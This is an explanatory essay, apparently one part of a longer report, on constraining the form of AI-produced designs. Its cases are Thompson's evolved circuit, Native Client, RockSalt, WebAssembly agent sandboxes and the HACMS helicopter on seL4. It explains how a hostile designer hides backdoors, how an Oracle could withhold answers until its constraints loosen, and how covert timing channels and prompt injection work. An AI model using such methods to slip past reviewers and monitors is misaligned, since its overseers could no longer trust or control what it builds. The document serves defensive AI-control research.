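# Constraining the form of AI-produced designs to make concealment harder

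## Accidental side effects, concealed functions and rules about form

A form constraint is a rule about how designers must build or present something, in addition to the requirement that it work. Such rules are common in engineering. An electronics team may let signals change only on a clock tick, and an aviation regulator tests the aircraft and also asks the manufacturer how each subsystem works. In AI safety, form constraints are a possible defence against designs from AI systems whose aims nobody can confirm. An AI may produce a program, circuit or plan that does its job but also does something else, by accident or because the AI hid it there. Restricting the design's form may leave less room for accidental side effects and hidden functions.

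An *artifact* is the thing designed, whether a program, a circuit, a proof, a model or a plan. An *untrusted designer* is a person or AI system whose work may contain undisclosed functions. The *specification* is a written statement of what the artifact must and must not do. The *checker* is the program or person that decides whether the artifact meets the specification or the form constraint.

An *accidental side effect* is an unwanted effect that nobody selected for. For example, a program may slowly fill a computer's memory because its author forgot to release what it had used. A *concealed function* is an unwanted effect that the designer put in and chose so that checks would miss it, such as a login routine accepting a secret password that no tester will ever type. The two can look identical in code, since a missing safety check looks the same whether the author forgot it or left it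 out on purpose, but checking works very differently against them.

### Four kinds of constraint

The most familiar constraint is that designs must be simple, modular or readable. The designer must use only a small set of permitted parts, keep the parts separate, or write in a way that a person can follow, so that a checker can review the whole artifact.

Another constraint requires the designer to attach a proof that the artifact meets its specification, which a small program then checks. *Provably safe systems* (2023) describes an extreme version of this idea. In its example of terrorists who use AI to build a virus, the design software would release only designs with a proof of safety for humans, and neither the DNA synthesis machines nor the drones meant to spread the virus would run without a proof. The physicist Max Tegmark makes a more modest case in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. When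 an AI works out how to steer a rocket, he argues, people should have it write a steering program, verify that program, and fly it instead of the neural network. In both cases, a proof is only as trustworthy as its *trusted base*, which is everything that must be correct and free of sabotage for the check to be valid. That includes the proof checker, the hardware it runs on and the specification.

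Independent redesign means having several designers build the same artifact from one specification and comparing the results. The risk is *common failure*, where two or more supposedly independent designs or checkers fail on the same input. Finally, in trusted editing, a trusted but often less capable party rewrites or repairs the untrusted designer's work.

All four have a *usefulness cost*: what the constraint takes away in performance, range of designs, money or time.

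### A circuit that used cells it was not connected to

An electronics experiment shows that an artifact can differ greatly from its diagram even when no one is trying to hide anything. Adrian Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit on a real chip. A genetic algorithm scores a population of candidate designs and breeds the next generation from the better ones, with random changes. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of logic cells that software can rewire. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of its 64 × 64 cells, and a string of 1,800 bits set what each cell computed and which neighbours it took input from.

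The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this trivial, but Thompson allowed no clock and no parts outside the chip, so cells that react within a few nanoseconds had to distinguish periods about five orders of magnitude longer. The computer loaded each of 50 candidates onto the chip, played it ten half-second tones in random order, and scored it only on the difference between its average outputs for the two tones. The last stray spikes had disappeared by around generation 4,100, and the run ended after 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

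Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. Tracing every path that could lead to the output ruled out about half of the hundred. Next, Thompson's software fixed cells at a constant 0 or 1, one after another, and kept each change that did no harm. Thirty-two cells were necessary, and some of them had no connected path to the output. Fixing one of these in the top-left corner produced stray pulses or a short delay. Fixing one in the bottom-right corner degraded the circuit severely, although no neighbouring cell took its result as an input. Thompson suspected that these cells acted through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling between adjacent components, but did not establish which.

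The circuit also depended on its position on the chip. When Thompson loaded the final population onto a different region of the same chip, the previous best circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored full performance. The circuit worked over the 10 °C range that occurred during the run, but its output became unsteady when a light bulb beside the chip warmed it to 43 °C and when open laboratory windows on a cool evening brought it down to 23.5 °C. Later tests on a second, nominally identical chip also showed worse performance. Modern chips vary in the same way. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded one hand-made oscillator onto four chips of a single model and measured frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz.

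The circuit's dependence on one patch of silicon at one range of temperatures was an accidental side effect. It arose because the score rewarded telling the tones apart and did not penalize the dependence. An engineer who read the wiring diagram would have deleted the unconnected cells as useless and broken the circuit.

Conventional electronics avoids this by constraining the form of designs. As Thompson describes it, designers break a system into parts they can understand separately, restrict how the parts may interact, and repeat this level by level. Thompson deliberately dropped the restrictions and thought this helped, because the evolved circuit probably used much less silicon than a human designer would need for the same task. Following the conventional rules would make designs less useful by giving up that saving.

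### Why intent changes the numbers

The genetic algorithm had no information about circuit diagrams and no incentive to exploit what they omit. A designer who understood the diagrams could have used the same coupling deliberately to hide a function from a reviewer, because the diagram does not show it.

Suppose reviewers catch 95% of the flaws an artifact could contain. A random flaw then gets past them 5% of the time. But a designer who wants a flaw in the artifact and knows how the reviewers work will choose one from the remaining 5%, and it will pass almost every time. Raising the catch rate to 99.9% cuts the number of random flaws that get through fiftyfold, but it barely hinders this designer as long as a usable flaw remains among the last 0.1%.

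Even partial knowledge helps a lot. If a designer can predict the reviewers' verdict on any given flaw with 90% accuracy and submits only flaws it expects to pass, about 32% of them will pass, compared with 5% of randomly chosen flaws. At 99% accuracy, 84% will pass. A designer with no insight can get a similar result by trial and error if it has a copy of the review to practise on. In that case, 59 independent attempts give a 95% chance of finding at least one flaw that passes.

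The phrase "as long as a usable flaw remains" matters because most flaws are of no use to anyone. If only 20 possible flaws would serve the designer's purpose, and reviewers have an independent 95% chance of catching each one, there is a 36% chance that they catch all 20 and leave the designer none to use. With 100 useful flaws, that chance falls to 0.6%. Catching every flaw in some class would therefore hinder a designer who knows how the review works, and so would reducing the number of useful flaws the artifact could contain. A form constraint can help with both.

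### Whether people can check what they could not have made

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, thinks people will be unable to check an AI's output when checking matters most. He is concerned with a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. People cannot perform such an act today, so he reasons that an AI that could plan one must know things about the world that people do not. People therefore could not use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan would do. If they could, the AI would be weaker than they are in that field. Yudkowsky concludes that no output is both powerful enough for a pivotal act and checkable by humans. Similarly, someone in the thirteenth century could study the drawings of an air conditioner and still not see why cold air comes out, because the machine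 relies on physics that nobody then knew.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Yudkowsky's list "AGI Ruin", AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) calls this claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". Christiano first rejects the framing, arguing that AI systems could lower the risk through many smaller contributions, including alignment research, none of them decisive alone. Christiano also argues from experience that in almost every field of research and development, verifying work is much easier than producing it. Asked for examples, Christiano named computer chips, theories in physics, and software, provided that the software's checker can run the program, get clear explanations and see good tests.

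*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a later critical essay, takes this belief about verification to be the main source of its disagreement with Christiano. A comment on the essay traces the intuition to problems in the class NP, which are roughly those where anyone can quickly check a proposed solution, such as a filled-in sudoku. The absence of a concealed function can't be checked this way, because it means that no possible input, whether a password, a date or a message, sets off anything extra. Someone who finds such an input can quickly demonstrate it, but a million runs without finding one don't prove that none exists.

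Critics pressed Christiano on deliberate deception in particular. Christiano granted that someone could deliberately make hardware that only looks useful, but thought this would be harder than making useful hardware. He also thought that recognising a good argument that the hardware is fake would be easier than building the fake. This is a reasonable answer for flaws that somebody finds and can point to, but a weaker one for the secret password, because nobody would have a reason to look for it.

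Christiano's conditions are a kind of form constraint, since they require the program to come with explanations and tests. Neither side shows how many useful artifacts can meet such conditions. Yudkowsky's argument concerns plans that depend on unknown facts about the world, and a sorting program or a file parser doesn't depend on such facts.

### Search and design

Alex Flint (2020), in *Search versus design*, argues that whether an artifact can be checked depends on how it was made. In *search*, someone states an objective and a process tries many candidates until one scores well. Thompson's circuit and trained neural networks are both products of search. In *design*, the builder alternates between putting things together and reorganising them into parts. Each part has what Flint calls a helpful story, a description simple and accurate enough that others can use the part without studying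 its insides. Flint calls an artifact comprehensible if it consists of comprehensible parts with a limited amount of glue between them. A checker can then verify each story by looking inside one part at a time.

Flint's example is a program that must sort lists of integers correctly because lives depend on it. A trained network may pass every test, but the tests only cover lists up to some length and numbers up to some size, and nothing guarantees its behaviour beyond those limits. To trust the network, Flint would have to take it apart and write down what each piece does. A hand-written sorting algorithm is already divided into pieces. The great majority of possible programs are tangled instead, so a search that does not reward comprehensibility will almost always return a tangled one.

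It matters that a design and its explanation be developed together. Flint discusses a medical network that Wu and colleagues trained so that a decision tree, a short chain of yes-or-no questions, would approximate its answers. The tree and the network agreed on about 85 to 90% of test cases. The tree doesn't explain the network's answers in the remaining cases, where a function could easily be concealed.

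Sources disagree about how much performance is lost by making a design comprehensible. Flint reports the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's view that most black-box models have an interpretable counterpart that is nearly as accurate but harder to find. Thompson's experience with silicon suggests otherwise, though the two cases are very different. Flint also wrote in 2020 that nobody knew how to automate design. That claim is out of date, since language models now write programs divided into named and documented functions. But Flint had in mind builders who want others to understand their work. If the designer is untrusted, its stories about its design also have to be checked.

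### Taking the choice away from the designer

The informed designer's advantage comes from choosing among possible designs, so one response is to limit that choice. Simon Fischer (2024), in *How to safely use an optimizer*, imagines an "Oracle", a very powerful system that finds solutions to stated problems but may be pursuing some other goal. Let *S* be the set of outputs that are good enough for the user, and *D* the outputs within *S* that are dangerous because they also serve the Oracle's goal. Fischer assumes that *D* is far smaller than *S*, since outputs that also secretly accomplish something difficult should be rare among those that are good enough.

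The user then draws a random rule, using a hash function that assigns each possible output to one of *m* bins, and accepts only outputs that land in one chosen bin. Each output survives with probability 1/*m*, so the chance that at least one dangerous output survives is at most |*D*|/*m*, while about |*S*|/*m* good-enough outputs remain. For illustration, suppose *S* holds 10¹² outputs, *D* holds 1,000, and *m* is 10⁸. The chance that a dangerous output survives is then at most 1 in 100,000, and about 10,000 good-enough outputs remain. Knowing the rule does not help the Oracle, because very likely no dangerous output satisfies it.

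The guarantee depends on picking *m* between the sizes of two sets that nobody can count, and Fischer admits to having no concrete method for that. The user will also be tempted to lower *m* and ask again if the Oracle returns nothing, so a deceptive Oracle could withhold its answers until the rule is loose enough to allow a dangerous one.

The pseudonymous essayist gwern objected in the comments that Fischer was guarding against the wrong thing. Fischer's method deals with harm that someone inserts, but plans can also do harm through omissions, which are common because secure systems are rare and take deliberate work. In gwern's example, a user asks the Oracle for a plan to cure cancer and inspects it with every available tool. The plan contains no scheming, but it never mentions changing the default password on a database, and by the next day strangers have copied the Oracle and put it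 online. Fischer replied that this is ordinary security against people and accidents, which is much easier than defending against a superintelligence, and that one could simply keep the Oracle's machine off the internet. gwern answered that people had connected language models to the internet anyway.

Then gwern argued that a hostile Oracle needs little choice to do harm, imagining one that can influence a single decision and always picks a database with a record of insecure defaults over a safer one. Another commenter pointed out that Fischer's rule does not grant that power. If two outputs survive, the Oracle chooses between two complete plans selected by chance, and cannot pick which detail will differ. Fischer agreed. The correction is right, but much of gwern's point still holds. If half of all acceptable plans use the insecure database, the chance that at least one of two random survivors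 does is 75%. In the invented example above, if one acceptable plan in ten has a fatal omission, about 1,000 of the 10,000 survivors have it too. Random restriction removes dangers that are rare among working designs, such as a backdoor that relies on an obscure compiler bug, but not common ones, which a specification must name before any checker can reject them.

### Four questions for each case

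People have tried form constraints on machine code, aircraft software, written answers and mathematical proofs, among other things. The same four questions apply to each attempt.

- What does the rule forbid? A ban on certain instructions and a demand for readable code exclude different flaws, and either may miss the flaw that matters.
- What must people still trust? Every check has a trusted base, and a designer who can reach into it has no need to defeat the check.
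- What does the rule cost? The price may be slower programs, months of expert labour, or designs like Thompson's that become impossible.
- Does the rule hold against a designer who knows it? A good record against random mistakes does not settle this, for the reason that the 95% example gives. The evidence has to come from a proof that covers every case, or from people who knew the rule and tried hard to get something past it.

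## Native Client: machine code restricted so that it can be checked

Google's Native Client let web pages run machine code, the raw instructions that a processor executes, inside a visitor's browser. Games and simulations needed the speed of machine code, but running a stranger's code is dangerous because it can normally use the operating system to read files or start other programs. Microsoft's earlier ActiveX system relied on users to decide whether they trusted a program's publisher, and attackers often exploited their mistakes. *Native Client* (Yee, Sehr and colleagues, 2009) describes a design that needs no trust in the publisher. The browser ran a program only after a small checker on the visitor's computer had read all of its machine code and confirmed that it followed a strict layout.

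Native Client's designers assumed that a program's author was hostile. A submitted program could contain any bytes, and an accepted one could try to break out by any means the rules allowed, such as passing nonsense to the browser or exploiting the exact timing of parallel threads. Yee and colleagues contrast this with Nooks, a system that isolates device drivers inside an operating system. Nooks protects only against bugs, so it doesn't need layout rules.

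### One string of bytes, two programs

A checker must find an instruction before it can ban it. This is hard on x86 processors, the family used in most PCs, because their instructions range from 1 to 15 bytes and nothing marks where one ends and the next begins. The processor starts decoding at whatever address the last jump specified.

The five bytes B8 CD 80 00 00, written in hexadecimal, form one harmless instruction that puts the number 32,973 into a register, one of the processor's small storage slots. If the processor starts at the second byte instead, it first reads CD 80, which on 32-bit Linux is a call to the operating system. A reviewer who reads the program from the top sees only the harmless instruction. The author can run the hidden call with a single jump to that second byte from elsewhere in the program. A bug can have the same effect if it overwrites a stored address with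 one that points into the middle of an instruction.

Computer scientist Greg Morrisett told The Register (2011) that checking every possible reading of a program was infeasible. Earlier sandboxes avoided this problem by using processors whose instructions all have the same length. In *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture* (2006), McCamant and Morrisett handled x86 by forcing instructions into alignment, and Google built on their method.

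### How the layout rules leave one reading

The checker starts at the first byte and decodes one instruction after another, recording where each begins. It rejects the program if it finds a banned instruction. The remaining rules ensure that the processor can start decoding only at one of the recorded positions.

Many jumps have a fixed destination written into the instruction, and the checker looks for that destination in its list. A jump to the second byte of the example above would fail this test.

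Other jumps take their destination from a register, whose contents may depend on what a user types, so a checker cannot determine in advance where they lead. Native Client controls these jumps with two rules. The first is that no instruction may cross an address divisible by 32, which divides the code into 32-byte blocks that each begin with an instruction. The second is that immediately before each computed jump, the program must set the last five bits of the destination to zero, which rounds it down to a multiple of 32, so the jump always lands at the start of a block. If an author shifted the code so that the hidden CD 80 fell at the start of a block, the instruction beginning with B8 would cross the boundary and the checker would reject the program.

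An attacker might try to skip the rounding by going straight to the computed jump. To prevent this, the rounding and the computed jump must be in the same block, and no fixed jump may target the computed jump. The rules also ban the ordinary return instruction, which takes its destination from memory, because another thread could change the address between the rounding and the jump. Programs must instead load the address into a register, round it and jump to it.

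The operating system makes the code read-only once it has loaded, because the check would be useless if the program could rewrite itself afterwards.

Native Client protected memory using the segment registers of 32-bit x86 processors, which define a region of memory and block any access outside it. It gave each program a 256 MB region and banned the instructions that change those registers. It also banned direct calls to the operating system. A program that needed memory or a new thread had to call Native Client's trusted runtime through fixed entry points.

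Yee and colleagues prove in a few lines that, under the jump rules, the processor can go from a recorded instruction only to another address that the checker recorded. If the processor runs on to the next instruction, the checker has already recorded that address as the next beginning. If it follows a fixed jump, the target is recorded, because the checker would otherwise have rejected the program. If it follows a computed jump, the address is a multiple of 32, and the checker recorded every one of those. The proof covers every input, including a secret password that no tester would try.

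### Rejecting harmless code

A simple calculator program compiled in the usual way would fail the check because it contains ordinary return instructions and some of its instructions cross block boundaries. The checker does not assess whether these would ever cause harm.

No algorithm can work out, for every possible program, which instructions will eventually run, so a checker that must always give an answer will either accept some dangerous programs or reject some harmless ones. Native Client rejects any program it cannot analyse, including some harmless ones, and leaves the author to supply code that it can analyse. If Native Client's checker is correct, no accepted program can run a hidden instruction, even one written by a hostile designer who knows the rules.

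Developers could follow the rules with little effort because compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code, applied them automatically. Google changed fewer than 1,000 lines of the standard GNU tools to make them produce conforming programs. These tools did not have to be trusted, because the checker examined their output. Even a sabotaged compiler could not produce a program that passed the check and then escaped its restrictions. Google's checker had fewer than 600 statements of C, few enough for people to review thoroughly.

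### What the rules cost

Yee and colleagues compiled 16 programs from SPEC2000, a standard set of processor benchmarks, under the layout rules. The programs ran less than 5% slower on average. Two ran slightly faster, and a Perl interpreter slowed the most, by 13%. Most of the slowdown came from alignment, because the compiler fills gaps with instructions that do nothing and the larger program fits less well into the processor's fast instruction memory. Code size grew by between 2.3% and 57.5%.

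Porting existing software to Native Client was often easy. A video decoder of about 11,000 lines needed about 20 more, and the game Quake ran at practically the same frame rate as before.

The restrictions on what programs could do mattered more. Programs could not open local files or network connections directly, or start other processes. An invalid memory access ended the program at once. Programs also could not generate new machine code as they ran, as fast implementations of languages such as Java do.

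Native Client's layout rules are much less of a burden than the design rules that Thompson dropped, because they restrict how the author arranges a calculation but hardly limit what the program can calculate.

### RockSalt: proving the checker correct

The short proof about jumps assumes that the checker decodes x86 instructions correctly, but early versions sometimes decoded them incorrectly. Google's tests with randomly altered programs exposed critical defects, and entrants in a public contest in 2009 found bugs that attackers could have exploited.

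In *RockSalt* (2012), Morrisett, Tan and colleagues built a replacement for Google's checker, with a machine-checked proof of correctness. RockSalt compares the bytes with three patterns and rejects anything that doesn't match: instructions that do not jump, jumps with a fixed destination, and the pair that rounds an address and jumps to it. It records where each match begins, then confirms that every fixed jump leads to one of those positions and that every block starts at one. The core is about 80 lines in Coq, a language for writing programs and proofs that a computer can check. The version meant for use is under 100 lines of C, plus automatically generated tables that describe the patterns. On a program with about 200,000 lines of source code, RockSalt took 0.24 seconds and Google's checker took 0.90.

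The short checker depends on about 5,000 lines of definitions, mostly a mathematical model of the processor, and another 10,000 lines of proofs. The theorem guarantees that any program the checker accepts will stay in its sandbox, but not that the checker will accept every safe program.

A proof about a model is only useful if real processors behave like the model. Morrisett and colleagues compared the model with real processors on more than 10 million executed instructions. The tests missed a flipped bit in the model's description of a rarely used form of the "move" instruction. The team found it only when they failed to prove that no string of bytes could stand for two instructions.

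RockSalt still left gaps. Its C checker was a hand translation from Coq that was tested but not proved correct. RockSalt did not handle floating-point instructions, which most programs use for calculations with fractions. Its model also left out parallel threads, which Native Client allowed, so the proof does not fully cover a program that uses several threads to attack the sandbox.

### What the guarantee covers

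RockSalt's theorem covers where a program reads and writes, where it jumps, and which instructions it runs, but not whether the program does what its author claims. A photo editor could pass every check and still secretly damage one picture in a thousand. It could also send the pictures to its author, because Native Client programs could reach the network through the web page's JavaScript. A login routine that also accepts a hidden second password would pass, since comparing the input with that password needs no forbidden instruction.

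Leaks through timing also fall outside the guarantee. Processors predict which way a program will go and start work before the prediction is confirmed. They discard the results of a wrong prediction, but traces remain in the cache, a small fast memory, and a program can detect them by timing its own memory accesses. Such attacks, which became widely known as Spectre in 2018, can reveal data outside a sandbox even though the program never officially reads it. RockSalt's model contains registers and memory but no clock or cache, so its proof cannot rule out these attacks. *Lightweight Fault Isolation* (Yedidia, 2024) presents a successor to Native Client with defences against basic Spectre attacks.

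### WebAssembly

Google later retired Native Client in favour of WebAssembly, a format that all major browsers support. WebAssembly consists of instructions for an imaginary processor, and the same file runs on different kinds of real processor. A program cannot jump to arbitrary addresses, and its code lies outside the memory it can address, so, as with Native Client, a checker can read each program in only one way.

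However, a compiler must then translate the checked program into machine code, which puts that compiler back into the trusted base. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) reports that developers of Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly, used language models to search it for three weeks and found 11 security flaws. Six were in its two compilers, and two of those six were critical because they could let a program escape the sandbox. One of the critical flaws was in translation rules that researchers had formally verified. The developers had since changed the rules without updating the formal model, and when they did update it, verification found the flaw. Neither critical flaw affected the most heavily used compiler setup.

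WebAssembly also tends to slow programs more than Native Client did, though the benchmarks differ. *Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI)* (Yedidia and Garfinkel, 2025) reports a 37.5% slowdown on SPEC 2017 for one way of running WebAssembly on ARM processors. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) measured a slowdown of 22 to 24% on a set of small numerical programs. For cryptographic code, *Performance of WebAssembly runtimes in 2026* (2026) found running times from 1.33 to 8.77 times those of native code, depending on the software that ran it. *Segue & ColorGuard* (2025) removed 44.7% of WebAssembly's overhead on an older SPEC suite by using x86 segment registers, the same hardware that Native Client relied on.

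Lightweight Fault Isolation goes back to checking the machine code itself. Yedidia and Garfinkel report a slowdown of about 7% and a checker of about 400 lines. On x86, their system again uses 32-byte blocks. LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, now includes support for the system, although the x86 part is unfinished.

### Running code written by AI

In 2025 and 2026, developers adopted WebAssembly for programs that AI agents write or choose. Microsoft's *Introducing Wassette* (2025) describes software that lets agents fetch WebAssembly tools and run them with only the access someone has granted. In *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026), a language model writes short programs that combine several web services, and each program can affect the outside world only through one function that the system controls. Akamai sells a WebAssembly sandbox for agents and their code.

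Often the AI writes a script in another language, and an interpreter compiled to WebAssembly runs it. *Running Untrusted Agent Code Without a Sandbox* (Lovell, 2026) describes agents whose JavaScript runs in a small interpreter of this kind. *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM* (Willison, 2026) does the same for Python, with limits on memory and on the number of operations. Only the interpreter has to meet WebAssembly's rules, so the AI's script can still be as tangled as the AI chooses. Willison challenged GPT-5.5 to break out of the sandbox, and it had not succeeded when he wrote, but he still recommends the software only to people willing to take a significant risk.

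Lovell separates protecting the host computer from limiting what an agent may do with its permissions. In his example, an agent planning a wedding can read the private budget and send email to suppliers. A guest's reply containing hostile instructions could make the agent read the budget and send a supplier "approved" changes. The agent's code would stay in its sandbox, because it would use only functions that the agent's owner had provided.

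## A helicopter whose software was split into isolated parts

Native Client confined a single program, but an aircraft runs many programs that have to exchange data, so a hostile one can also do harm through the others. From 2012 to 2017, the US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), in which engineers rebuilt the software of several vehicles as isolated parts. Professional attackers, known as the Red Team, then received control of one part and tried to reach the rest. The two aircraft in the programme were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself but carried a safety pilot during tests.

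The helicopter's original mission computer, which communicated with the ground station and managed the camera, ran 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the Red Team compromised the helicopter within an hour, through faults involving components from other suppliers. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) adds that the attackers could then have crashed it or sent it anywhere they liked. When all the code runs as one program, a concealed function in the camera code can access the same memory as the code that commands the flight computer.

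### Permissions for each part

The rebuilt mission computer ran on seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and has full control of the hardware. A microkernel contains only the few functions that need such control. seL4 keeps programs in separate regions of memory and carries messages between them. To affect anything outside its own region, a program needs a *capability*, a record that identifies one object and lists what the program may do with it. Programs can't forge capabilities, because the kernel stores them all.

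This lets engineers apply *least privilege*, the rule that each part gets only the permissions its job requires. Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe two theorems showing that seL4 enforces this rule in a suitably configured system. No part can ever gain more access than the system's written policy gives it, or change data that the policy doesn't let it change. The theorems hold whatever code the parts run, including hostile code.

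Suppose a helicopter has a camera part that detects obstacles and a flight-control part that steers. The camera part is allowed only to read the camera and send flight control one kind of message, "turn by this many degrees". The camera part's author has hidden a function in it that starts when a certain symbol painted on a roof comes into view. That function can't rewrite the steering code, use the radio or read the secret key that authenticates commands from the ground, because the camera part doesn't have permission to do any of these. A reviewer can establish this from the list of permissions without reading the camera code or knowing about the symbol.

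The hidden function can still send false turns. If flight control accepts turns of up to 5 degrees ten times a second, the function can send enough messages for a 180-degree turn in less than four seconds. A better interface limits the total turn, so that flight control ignores any message that would take the helicopter more than 5 degrees from its planned heading. The function could then put the helicopter about 870 metres off course after 10 kilometres, but couldn't send it to a new destination. The camera code still needs no review, but somebody has to check the few lines that enforce the limit.

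The quadcopter's designers assumed that its camera software was hostile. They put it and the Wi-Fi link in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own copy of Linux. A small cryptography component held the keys. Only this component could pass messages towards the flight computer, and it forwarded only authenticated commands from the ground. If it works correctly, nothing inside the virtual machine can command the flight computer. On the helicopter, the camera's virtual machine could also send data to the mission manager, which had to check the data before using it.

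### What the attackers achieved

HACMS ran in three phases of 18 months, and the Red Team tested the vehicles after each. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the team had all the source code and design documents. After the first phase, the team spent six weeks trying to disrupt the rebuilt quadcopter by radio, but failed. That version didn't yet use seL4, so the result is evidence for its other protections, such as a programming language that rules out memory errors and a proof that the quadcopter drops unauthenticated messages.

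The second phase tested isolation by giving the Red Team administrator access to the Linux partition, where it could run any code. After six weeks it had neither escaped from the partition nor disrupted the operation of either aircraft. In one test it attacked from inside the quadcopter's software during flight and destroyed the camera application, but every function needed for flying kept working.

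The third phase added attacks by insiders and suppliers. In February 2017, the helicopter flew a course in Arizona with a safety pilot aboard while hostile camera software and a virus from a maintenance USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew safely and the pilot never touched the controls. This test comes close to the case of an untrusted designer, because the camera software was hostile when it was installed and the defence worked without anyone having to find the hostile code.

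These are better tests than most form constraints get, because the attackers knew the design and started from inside the system. But the tests covered only what one team could find in six weeks, and only the rebuilt parts of the software. The helicopter's flight computer kept a commercial operating system that had no correctness proof, and relied on the mission computer to protect it. HACMS also assumed that the hardware was correct. In its final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, the Red Team called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack" and reported no failure of isolation in the formally verified components.

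### What isolation cost

Proving that seL4's code matches its specification took the most work. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report 8,700 lines of C and about 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. The team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take 6 person-years.

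Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons the proof took so much work. Nobody can write down concisely what a kernel should do, and a microkernel is not itself modular, so its proof doesn't divide into independent pieces.

Student projects and an adaptation to another processor exposed 16 defects in the C code before verification began in earnest, and verification then exposed another 144. Many were simple mistakes such as typos, but some could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

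Changing a proved kernel can also take a lot of work. When the team added a system call that combined several existing ones, the programming took a day and the new proof less than a person-week. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and took about a person-year. AI is now reducing this work. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that generated about 6.5 million lines of proof for the code of the Signal messaging protocol.

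An aircraft maker doesn't have to repeat the kernel proof. Klein, Andronick and colleagues estimate that the proof work for a new system takes only person-weeks if the system suits the approach, because tools generate the system-specific proofs.

Splitting the software added little runtime overhead. Sending a message through seL4 took 224 processor cycles in 2009, compared with 206 for a similar kernel's hand-tuned version. The message code that the team later proved correct took 227. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling. Each additional boundary adds messages, though, so designers have to decide how finely to split a system.

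Boeing's engineers, with some help from the researchers, split the existing helicopter software in stages. They first ran the whole mission system in one virtual machine on seL4, which added no security but gave them a base to work from. They then divided it among several virtual machines with narrow channels between them, and rewrote critical parts to run directly on seL4. They wrote much of the new code in Ivory, a language that prevents memory errors by banning some common programming techniques, such as variable-length arrays. They left the camera software on Linux because the benefit of rewriting it didn't justify the work.

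### Hidden channels between parts

A hostile part that can't seize the controls may still try to pass a secret to another part. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) proved that the seL4 kernel can prevent this for a large class of channels. If the system runs twice from starting states that differ only in a secret held by part A, and part B observes the same things both times, then B has learned nothing about the secret. The theorem guarantees this for any two parts that the policy keeps apart. It covers every channel that works by storing information where another part can read it, including in the kernel's own memory.

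The proof exposed channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. One arises because the kernel destroys an object when the last capability for it disappears. What happens when one part deletes its capability therefore depends on whether another part still has one, and that difference can carry information. Murray and colleagues closed the channel by requiring that the system be set up with a spare copy of every such capability where no part can reach it, so that no part ever deletes the last one.

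Other conditions restrict what engineers can build. The parts must run in turn for fixed slices of time, and the channels between them can't change after start-up. Device drivers must repeatedly check their devices, because the kernel isn't allowed to deliver their interrupt signals. The proof also assumes that the hardware is correct and that no device writes directly to memory. The proof took about 51 person-months, including changes to the kernel and its specification. In August 2026, the verification company Proofcraft (2026) completed a confidentiality proof for seL4 on 64-bit Arm processors.

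Murray and colleagues' proof, like RockSalt's, does not cover timing. A part that holds a secret can slow another part down in a pattern by using the caches they share. The other part can read the pattern with a clock, even though no message has passed between them.

*Time Protection* (Ge, 2018) presented a defence for seL4. When the processor switches between parts, the kernel clears the processor's internal records of recent activity. The kernel also gives each part its own share of the larger caches and makes every switch last as long as the slowest possible one, so that its length reveals nothing. This removed most of the leakage, but common x86 and Arm processors kept some traces that no available instruction could clear. Other researchers later added an instruction for this to an open-source processor, which required 0.4% more silicon.

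In *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) proved that such a defence works if the kernel and hardware meet stated conditions. Their proof covers only a single processor core and parts that don't communicate, and they had not yet connected it to seL4's existing proofs. Sison (2026) notes that the effort relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software, in effect a set of guarantees about what the processor does. Useful systems need parts that communicate, and in a September 2026 talk, *Where are we with Time Protection*, Sison presented new mechanisms for sending one-way messages without timing channels. A next step was to prove that these mechanisms work.

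### Harm within the permissions

As in Native Client, a part can also do harm without breaking any rule. The quadcopter's cryptography part must be able to send commands to the flight computer. If its author made it accept a second, secret key, every theorem about seL4 would still hold. Klein, Andronick and colleagues acknowledge that their approach suits only properties that the layout of the system can enforce with the help of a few small trusted parts. The approach becomes less useful as the trusted parts grow in size or number.

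A concealed function can also be divided among parts that each look harmless. Suppose a navigation part has access to the helicopter's secret position and sends requests to a camera part, which takes pictures and transmits them by radio. If the navigation part varies the timing of its requests according to the position, anyone who receives the pictures can work out the position from when they were taken. Someone reviewing the parts separately would see only slightly irregular requests from the navigation part and a camera part that takes pictures when requested. The policy permits both the requests and the radio transmissions, so the information-flow theorem does not rule out the leak.

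To catch it, a reviewer would have to trace everything the position can influence throughout the system. It is easier to remove the link and have the camera take pictures at a fixed rate, but then the helicopter can no longer reserve its pictures for the places that matter.

### If one AI wrote every part

seL4's theorems don't depend on the parts having different authors. Murray and colleagues assume that all software running on top of the kernel is malicious, works together and knows the code of the entire system. An AI that wrote all of it would still be unable to read or change anything that the theorems protect.

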